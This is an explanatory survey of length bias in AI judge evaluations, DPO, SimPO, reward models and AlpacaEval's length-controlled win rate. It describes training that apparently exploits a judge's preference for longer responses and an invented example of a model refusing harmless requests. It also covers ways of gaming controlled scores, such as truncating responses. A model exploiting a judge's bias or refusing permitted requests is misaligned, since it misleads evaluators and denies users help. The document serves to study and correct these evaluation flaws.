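Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. They subtract α times the length of a response from its reward, which changes the loss for each training pair to:

loss = −log σ(h + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

Here h is DPO's usual measure of how much more the model favours the preferred response than the starting model does, and σ again turns a number into a probability. The extra term makes the loss smaller when the preferred response is longer, so the model learns less from that pair. It learns more when the preferred response is shorter.

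GPT-4 compared the models' responses on 256 prompts with the preferred responses in the datasets. The penalty made responses much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The extra length from standard DPO therefore contributed little to the win rate, although 256 prompts are too few to rule out an effect of a few points. Park and colleagues name gpt-4-0613 as the judge in one place and gpt-4-1106-preview in another, so it is unclear which snapshot produced these results.

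In their headline result, which is larger, models with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher than standard DPO on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries, at the same average length. But to get standard DPO responses as short as the penalised ones, the researchers used a run with a high β, which keeps a model close to its starting point and so also gave it less freedom to improve in other ways. The comparison shows that a length penalty is a better way to get short responses than a high β, but not that removing length bias improves quality by 15% to 20%.

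In training on the dialogues, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of responses within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked then, although responses kept getting longer. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with responses almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO exploits GPT-4's preference for length early on and then fails to learn subtler features. The early peak fits this explanation, but the later plateau shows that GPT-4 did not keep rewarding extra length.

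DPO doesn't always lengthen responses this much. When the same researchers trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on the UltraFeedback dataset, responses grew by only 9%. The penalty made almost no difference here to their length or to the model's MT-Bench score.

### Methods that raise the win rate without adding length

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tried to remove the incentive for length from the training objective. DPO sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses can produce larger updates and dominate training. SimPO averages them instead, and doesn't need DPO's frozen copy of the starting model. It also requires the preferred response's score to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin.

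The table gives AlpacaEval results for two starting models. AlpacaEval measures length in characters, and the length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 26.0% | 1,899 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% | 1,837 |
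| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO | 40.5% | 44.7% | 1,825 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 38.1% | 51.1% | 1,571 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO | 65.9% | 72.4% | 1,833 |

Longer responses can't explain the Llama gains, because the average length fell by 3% with DPO and 4% with SimPO. However, Meta's extensive training of the starting model may have lengthened its responses before these experiments. Gemma's responses became 17% longer. Its raw win rate rose by 27.8 points and its length-controlled win rate by 21.3, so length may account for roughly a quarter of the raw gain.

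Length can also change which method looks better. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model, a method called CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%), but DPO led once length was controlled (26.8% to 23.8%). Meng and colleagues report that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and suggest this may be why CPO sometimes beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts with no correction for length. Adding Park and colleagues' penalty to DPO made little difference in this comparison, changing the length-controlled win rate by −0.6 to +2.3 points across four starting models.

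SimPO averages a response's log probability over its tokens. Without this averaging, training produced long, repetitive responses, and the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Mistral-7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The raw win rate also fell, from 20.8% to 13.2%, so this kind of length evidently didn't improve win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Meng and colleagues claim that SimPO exploits length very little, citing a length-controlled win rate that is consistently higher than the raw one. This isn't true of their Mistral-7B-Instruct model, which scored 32.1% with length controlled and 34.8% without. The comparison is also weak evidence, because a model whose responses are shorter than the baseline's will usually have a higher length-controlled than raw win rate, even if training has made its responses longer, as with Gemma. In some settings, SimPO's responses on AlpacaEval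 were up to 26% longer than DPO's.

A later variant of DPO also reduces the influence of length on training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this variant made responses 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance, especially on reasoning.

### Splitting a win rate by length

A paper that has kept its individual verdicts can split them by which response was longer. Here is an invented set of 100 comparisons without ties:

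| | Pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's response is longer | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| New model's response is shorter | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All pairs | 100 | 54 | 54% |

The new model's raw win rate is 54%, but the mean of its win rates in the two groups is 45%. That is the win rate it would have if its responses were longer than the baseline's in half of the pairs and its win rate within each group stayed the same. The new model appears to beat the baseline only because its responses are usually longer.

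The split shows that the new model wins more often when its response is longer, but it can't prove that the length caused the wins. Suppose the model refused ten harmless requests in the shorter group and lost all ten. Its 6 wins in that group would then have come from the other 10 pairs, a win rate of 60%, the same as when its response was longer. The low score in the shorter group would come entirely from needless refusals, not from length. The mean of 45% would understate the model's quality, because it gives the group with the refusals half the weight instead of a fifth.

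The 45% also has a margin of error of about 11 points, because one group has only 20 pairs, so we can't be sure that the model is worse than the baseline. The split treats a response five words longer the same as one five hundred words longer. Singhal and colleagues' narrow bands reduce that problem, but we can't tell from them either whether the longer responses contained something useful.

If the split shows a large gap, the team can read a sample of the short losses to find out why the model lost them. It can also test the judge on pairs with equal content.

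### Does safety training make responses longer?

Training for safety may have the opposite effect on length. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and it tended to score longer responses lower (correlation about −0.3). PPO with this reward didn't make responses longer. They point out that a short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless. This was a small side experiment, and the model's responses eventually became strange, so it is only a rough guide to models trained for both safety and helpfulness.

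A model trained for both helpfulness and safety could become wordier on some prompts and briefer on others. Suppose 70% of test prompts are ordinary and 30% are harmful, and responses to both average 200 words before training. After training, responses to ordinary prompts average 260 words, while responses to harmful prompts average 60 because the model refuses more often. The overall average is still 200 words (0.7 × 260 + 0.3 × 60), even though responses to ordinary prompts are 30% longer. A paper that reports separate win rates for helpfulness and safety should therefore also report separate lengths for ordinary and harmful prompts.

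A long, explanatory refusal probably beats a curt one under some judge prompts but not others. Padding a refusal shouldn't help much with a prompt like Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's, but the safety prompt in *Safe RLHF* favours a refusal that adds useful advice. A judge asked separately about helpfulness would probably also prefer the explanatory refusal if it pointed the user to a safe alternative.

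Developers may also disagree about whether short or long refusals are better. Borisov and colleagues plan to add harmful requests to YapBench, and describe the desired response as a short, firm refusal. By that standard, a judge that rates a long explanation higher is rewarding unnecessary text. A team could find out whether its own judge rates short or long refusals higher by writing one of each for about 100 harmful requests and having the judge compare each pair using its usual safety prompt.

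### When reward models penalise length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried to remove length bias from the rewards given by already trained reward models. They estimated the average reward for responses of each length and subtracted it. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, with individual changes from about −1 to +9. They also used the corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO, and the resulting models had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tested.

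The correction assumes that longer responses are, on average, no better than shorter ones. When users benefit from extra detail, the correction would remove some of the reward that a longer response deserves.

Reward models can also learn to penalise length too much. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and then a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the short and wordy correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

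None of the five did. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias. They chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a shorter, incorrect one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for wordiness, and seem to have overcorrected. Nearly 500 words is a lot for a school mathematics problem, so a mild penalty for length would be reasonable between two correct solutions, but it shouldn't outweigh correctness.

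Fein and colleagues could reduce both kinds of bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) over wordy correct solutions and over concise ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with length. They removed the activations' component along that direction before the model calculated its reward. This narrowed the gap between the wordy and concise versions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones.

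A language model trained with a reward that penalises length would probably write shorter responses. If the judge favoured length, the win rate would then understate the model's improvement. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score responses but not how language models change when trained on those scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

There is little evidence that chat models in general have become briefer. Among 57 models with known release dates, Borisov and colleagues found that newer ones used slightly more unnecessary text on simple prompts, but the correlation was weak (0.21) and could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, used the least unnecessary text of the 76 models they tested.

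## Can the effect of length be removed from a win rate?

The effect of length can be only partly removed from a win rate. A regression can estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. On AlpacaEval, these estimates match Chatbot Arena voters' ranking of models more closely than raw win rates do. But the regression can't separate a judge's preference for length from the real value of a longer response, and developers can still game the corrected score. Telling the judge to ignore length is easier, but there is hardly any evidence that it works.

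### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues ask what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if the evaluated model's responses had the same length as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, because shortening or lengthening a response also changes what it says. They instead fit a logistic regression to the verdicts that the judge has already given. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it has three terms:

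P(judge prefers m) = σ[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

As in the Chatbot Arena regression, σ turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the second, d is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts for this model vary with length. In the third, γx is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients measure how much each model's results depend on it. If the baseline is much better at coding than at other tasks, for instance, it will be harder to beat on coding instructions.

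The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. A standardised difference of 1.2 gives 0.83, and a difference of 2.4 gives 0.98.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero for every instruction. The second term disappears, and they average the remaining probabilities over all 805 instructions:

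length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

This example uses invented values for one prompt. The model is slightly weaker than the baseline, its response is much longer, and the instruction term is zero.

| | As observed | With equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Length term | 0.8 × tanh(1.2) = 0.67 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.27 | −0.4 |
| Chance that the judge prefers the model | 57% | 40% |

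The corrected figure keeps two properties of a win rate. When the baseline is compared with itself, the strengths, lengths and ψ coefficients are equal, so every term is zero and σ(0) gives 50%. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, so a win rate of 40% becomes 60%. Most other corrections, such as dividing by length, lose these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties with a single regression across all the models on the leaderboard. They then hold these difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, using the 805 verdicts on its responses. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged.

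The fitted coefficients also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would compare. Claude 3 Opus has a controlled win rate of 40.4% against the baseline, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has 30.2%. If we ignore the instruction term, the difference in their log odds implies that Claude would beat GPT-4 on about 61% of instructions, although the judge never compared their responses directly.

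### What the correction changes

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They ran several models with their standard prompt, a request to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and a request for as much detail as possible.

| Evaluated model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
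|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

The correction shrinks the gap between the concise and detailed prompts from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, and almost eliminates it for Mixtral. It helps less with the other models. For the June version of GPT-4, the gap only falls from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly. Measuring the gap in points understates the correction's effect a little, because very low win rates can't differ by many points. In log odds, the gap falls by about 40% for the June GPT-4 and by a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

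Still, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raises its controlled win rate to 30.3%, level with the June GPT-4 under the standard prompt. The two models are five points apart when they get the same prompt. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a more detailed response can contain useful things that a shorter one left out. Without a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge, we can't say how large the gain should be.

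The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control. If there are no tied ranks, that means the typical difference between a model's two positions fell from nearly four places to just over two. The improvement is likely but not certain, as the bootstrap p-value is 0.07. (Against MT-Bench, whose correlation used 34 models, it is 0.06.)

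It is slightly surprising that the match improved, because Arena voters also tend to prefer longer responses. Perhaps the judge favoured length more than the voters did. Dubois and colleagues originally left length uncontrolled because human raters showed a similar preference, but came to think that developers could exploit the judge's preference more than people's. A partial correction might match the raw votes even better than a full one.

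The leaderboard of March 2024 shows which models gained and lost. Lengths are average characters per response.

| Model | Length | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |
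| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Snorkel's model, built on a small open model, led Claude 3 Opus by six points before the correction and trails it by ten after. Proprietary models mostly wrote shorter responses and moved up, while the biggest losses were among open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

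Guanaco is an exception, because its score falls with the correction even though its responses are shorter than the baseline's on average. The correction depends on how each model's wins and losses vary with length, so average length alone doesn't determine it.

### What a matching ranking leaves open

A judge can rank models correctly even when its win rates are wrong, and Dubois and colleagues' check with other judges shows how much this difference matters. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's responses.

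| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, so on these models they would have the same rank correlation with any human ranking. But their win rates for the June GPT-4 range from 20.5% to 34.3%. These rates can't all match how often people would prefer its responses at equal length, and the test against Chatbot Arena doesn't show which is closest.

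A good ranking also doesn't show that the individual verdicts are free of length bias. In *AudioJudge*, the judges favoured longer responses among pairs that people had called a tie, but still ranked the models almost correctly. The models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard have raw win rates from about 2% to 50%, so they differ far more than two versions of one model usually do.

Length control could make safety comparisons misleading. Suppose a baseline gives full instructions in response to harmful requests and the new model briefly refuses. If the judge prefers the refusals, the regression may fit a negative φ, meaning that shorter responses tend to win. With a model term of 0.2, a φ of −1 and a tanh value of −0.9, the new model's log-odds of winning would be 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, a win rate of 75%. Setting the lengths equal would cut this to 55%. The corrected figure estimates how well the model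 would do if its refusals were as long as the baseline's harmful instructions, which isn't useful to know. AlpacaEval's instructions don't target safety, so the results above don't show whether this happens.

The 0.98 correlation was also measured with the models and judge of early 2024. A team with a newer judge can fit the same regression to that judge's verdicts, but it would have to estimate new coefficients and check the new ranking against human votes again. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple and in English, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. If models beat the old baseline almost every time, there would also be very few losses from which to estimate the effect of length.

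### Length-balanced and length-normalised win rates

Two simpler corrections already existed. The length-balanced win rate is the mean of two win rates, one for the instructions where the model's response is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. In the earlier invented example, the model won 60% of the first kind and 30% of the second, so its length-balanced win rate was 45%. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept the one that performed best, a scaled logistic curve.

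| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompts for length | Gain from truncating responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The second column is the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, standard and detailed prompts. Length control does best on the first two measures, but its correlation is only 0.02 higher than that of the length-normalised rate. Since a gap of 0.04 had a p-value of 0.07, this lead is too small to separate the two methods confidently. Length control's lower sensitivity to the prompt is a stronger argument for it, as is the fact that its result can be read as a win rate.

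A handful of responses can count for half of the length-balanced rate. Suppose a developer keeps 40 excellent responses that are longer than the baseline's and win 85% of the time, and cuts the other 765 down to a few characters, so that they always lose. The raw win rate is 4%, but the length-balanced rate is the mean of 85% and 0%, or 42.5%. Even without cheating, a model that nearly always writes more than the baseline will have a very imprecise win rate for its few shorter responses.

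### Gaming the controlled score

The last column of the table comes from a deliberate attack of this kind. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's responses, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length, and cut the rest to a few characters. This nearly useless model had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a regression without safeguards raised it to 25.9%. Because the model lost when its responses were short and won when they weren't, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many more wins at equal length.

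The published version therefore adds a penalty for large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length. This reduced the truncated model's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times its raw win rate. However, a reader who saw the average length of its responses would immediately notice a problem. According to Dubois and colleagues, the penalty made no noticeable difference to models that had not been manipulated.

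Less blatant methods can also raise a controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits. Its controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length requested. That six-point range is wider than SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO on the same starting model, which was a main result of the SimPO paper. A developer could try several target lengths and report the best score. The length-constraints paper proposes stating the desired length in each instruction, because many prompts leave it unclear how long a good response should be.

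The regression can also go wrong when nobody is trying to game it. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length only if the length difference from the baseline varies across responses. Suppose a model's responses are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, so that the tanh value stays at about 0.9. A model term of 0.5 with no length effect predicts a win rate of 62%. So does a model term of −0.4 with a φ of 1, because −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. The two explanations fit the verdicts equally well, but the controlled win rate is 62% under the first and 40% under the second.

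The penalty on φ, the length coefficient, pushes the estimate toward attributing wins to the model itself rather than to the length of its responses. The penalty is meant to guard against truncation, but it may also let a model that always writes too much keep most of what it gained from length.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

Many judge prompts, including the default MT-Bench prompt, tell the model not to consider length. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the same instruction in separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness: "Do not let the length of the responses influence your evaluation."

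They didn't compare the results with those from a prompt without that sentence. The comparison may matter a good deal, because their method may well teach a model to write longer responses. It trains the model on preferences that another language model supplies. When Llama 2 70B supplied them for helpfulness, the preferred responses averaged 236 tokens and the rejected ones about 137. If GPT-4 Turbo favoured length despite the instruction, part of the reported win rate would come from that.

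There are reasons to doubt that telling the judge to ignore length works. The MT-Bench prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, but GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed on 35% of near-identical pairs. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repeated list in 91% of cases. If they had the default prompt, its instruction about length had little effect. These results don't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one with newer judges that follow instructions better.

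*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a stronger instruction that tells the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or else cutting the longer response to no more than 120% of the shorter one's length. It doesn't measure the effect of either. Its experiments concern a different use of prompts, but they give a reason to test such changes first. Appending generic rules to prompts that asked Qwen 2.5 7B to respond from supplied documents reduced the number of test cases the model passed from 26 of 30 to 9.

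Cutting the longer response doesn't make the comparison fair. If one response has 100 words and the other has 300, and the longer one is cut after 120 words, the judge sees a text that stops in the middle and may lack its conclusion. A length penalty can also overcorrect. For example, some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

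The best evidence that wording can help comes from the DPO study, where a prompt asking for concise summaries moved GPT-4's win rates closer to people's on two of the three sets of summaries. But conciseness is part of what makes a summary good, so the result may not carry over to a request for a detailed explanation.

Tests of more general improvements to the prompt don't show whether prompting can remove the effect of length. Soumik tested nine strategies for reducing bias, including scoring criteria, step-by-step reasoning and panels of judges, but not a plain instruction to ignore length. His combined prompt, run with the responses in both orders, raised agreement with MT-Bench voters by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Higher agreement doesn't show that a judge has stopped favouring longer responses, because the voters may favour them too.

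The team can easily test an instruction by running its judge with and without it, first on pairs that have the same content at two lengths, and then on pairs where the longer response is better because it is more complete. A useful instruction would produce more ties on the first set without causing wrong verdicts on the second.

### The two-line proof

Any attempt to estimate length bias from verdicts alone runs into the problem mentioned earlier, which Xu and colleagues prove in two lines. Their regression gives every response its own quality θ, instead of one strength for each model. As before, c is the judge's credit for elaboration, and x is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a terse one. If we add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtract it from c, the sum for responses a and b becomes:

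(θa + δxa) − (θb + δxb) + (c − δ)(xa − xb)

= θa − θb + c(xa − xb)

The sum hasn't changed, so researchers can use the verdicts to estimate only the apparent quality of each response, θ + cx, and not how much of it is real. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because they can show the same two responses in both orders.

Software will still produce an estimate of c. In the regression that Xu and colleagues studied, the estimate comes from the prior, the assumption about likely values that a Bayesian analysis starts with. Their prior treats quality as unrelated to elaboration, so any part of the apparent quality that varies with elaboration counts as bias, apart from some shrinkage towards zero. The four invented responses below illustrate this without the shrinkage.

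| Response | Style | Apparent quality | Corrected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Elaborate | 3 | 1 |
| B | Elaborate | 2 | 0 |
| C | Terse | 1 | 1 |
| D | Terse | 0 | 0 |

The elaborate responses average 2.5 and the terse ones 0.5, so the correction takes 2 points off A and B. The same verdicts are consistent with two cases. If the judge's bias toward elaboration adds 2 points, the correction is right, and A and C are equally good. If the judge has no such bias, A is the best response, and the correction wrongly reduces it to a tie with C.

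### When the correction helps and when it does harm

Xu and colleagues measured both outcomes. The table shows how many of the best responses ranked first before and after correction. The five named judges compared the factual responses described earlier, in which elaboration was unrelated to correctness.

| Judge or material | Best responses found, uncorrected | Best responses found, corrected |
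|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Simulated judge with no bias | 86% | 79% |
| SummEval, machine-written summaries | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, seven responses per prompt | 58% | 52% |

The correction helps cheap judges with a strong bias toward elaboration, makes no difference to GPT-4.1, and slightly harms judges with little or no such bias. The sample is small for several judges, and the gain is statistically significant on its own only for Llama and one other open model. A much simpler method, adjusting the scores for elaboration after the ranking, found 85% of the best responses on average across the biased judges, the same as the full regression. Running both orders and taking the majority verdict left the figure at 61%.

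On SummEval, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, so correcting for length removed real differences in quality. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 produced the ranking used as ground truth, so the correction may have removed a preference that GPT-4 shared with the judge.

In simulations, correcting for length helped when the correlation between quality and length was low and did harm when it was high. The correlation at which the correction began to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mostly on the number of responses and the strength of the judge's bias. If the judge is heavily biased, correction can help even when longer responses are somewhat better. However, a team can't calculate the correlation without already knowing the quality of the responses.

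Xu and colleagues therefore propose a test with a few trusted labels, which they call anchors. A team collects labels for some of the pairs, from people or from a strong judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. A harmful correction passed this test in 2 of 6,000 trials with five labels, and in none with ten or more. The trials reused 60 sets of responses, so the true failure rate for a new set could be as high as 6%.

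The test is too cautious, approving only 34% of helpful corrections with ten labels and 59% with 40. Forty labels from a strong judge also cost about ten times as much as judging one set of responses with GPT-4o-mini, although a team can reuse the decision for similar material. If the strong judge also favors longer responses, the test may reject a correction that people would approve.

### The same content at two lengths

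Having a judge compare two versions of the same content, as in the tests described earlier, separates c from θ, which collecting more of the original comparisons can't do. Both versions have the same θ, so only c and any position bias affect the win rate. If a judge with no position bias chose the elaborate version in 69% of such pairs, its c would be ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.8.

Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models as judges. They wrote each text in both versions and had the judges compare all the versions with one another. When they analysed the verdicts with a separate quality for each version, c remained undetermined. When they gave both versions of a text the same quality, eight texts were enough to make the best estimate of c about 49,000 times as likely as the least likely value within one point of it. The evidence kept growing as they added texts, up to the 40 they tried.

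The design has two practical limits. Someone has to write the second versions and check that they say the same thing as the first. The estimate also applies only to the kind of extra text in those versions, and a model under evaluation may write long responses of a different kind. This matters because GPT-4o-mini, as we have seen, rewards authoritative clauses but penalises obvious filler.

### Does the proof apply to AlpacaEval?

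Xu and colleagues don't analyse AlpacaEval's regression, and their proof doesn't apply to it directly because AlpacaEval estimates one strength for each model, not one quality for each of its 805 responses. Raising the strength raises the prediction by the same amount on every instruction, while raising φ changes it most where the lengths differ most. As long as a model's responses vary enough in length, strength and φ affect the verdicts differently, and more verdicts make the estimate of φ more precise.

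But reading φ as bias assumes that a model's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones, apart from differences between instructions. This assumption is much like the one Xu and colleagues criticise, and it is often doubtful, because a model may write more when it works through a hard problem properly and less when it refuses or gives up.

Suppose that extra length adds k to the real quality of a response and c to its appeal through the judge's taste. The regression then estimates φ = c + k, and nobody can tell from the verdicts how the total divides. In the worked example at the start, φ was 0.8 and the model term −0.4. The win rate for that prompt could be any of these:

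| Judge's taste (c) | Real benefit of length (k) | Win rate with only the taste removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 57% |

The length-controlled win rate is 40% in every row. This is a sound estimate of how the model would do if it wrote no more than the baseline, which is what Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate. An unbiased judge might give a different win rate for the responses the model actually wrote. Comparing responses of matched length, as AdapAlpaca does, avoids the regression but still removes both parts of the advantage.

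A team can estimate how much of its length effect is bias by measuring c on pairs with the same content, using the same judge, prompt and scale of length as in the regression, and comparing it with φ. If c is 0.2 and φ is 0.8, most of what length control removes is probably the effect of better content, and the raw win rate is the better guide to how good the responses are. If c and φ are about equal, the controlled win rate is the better guide.
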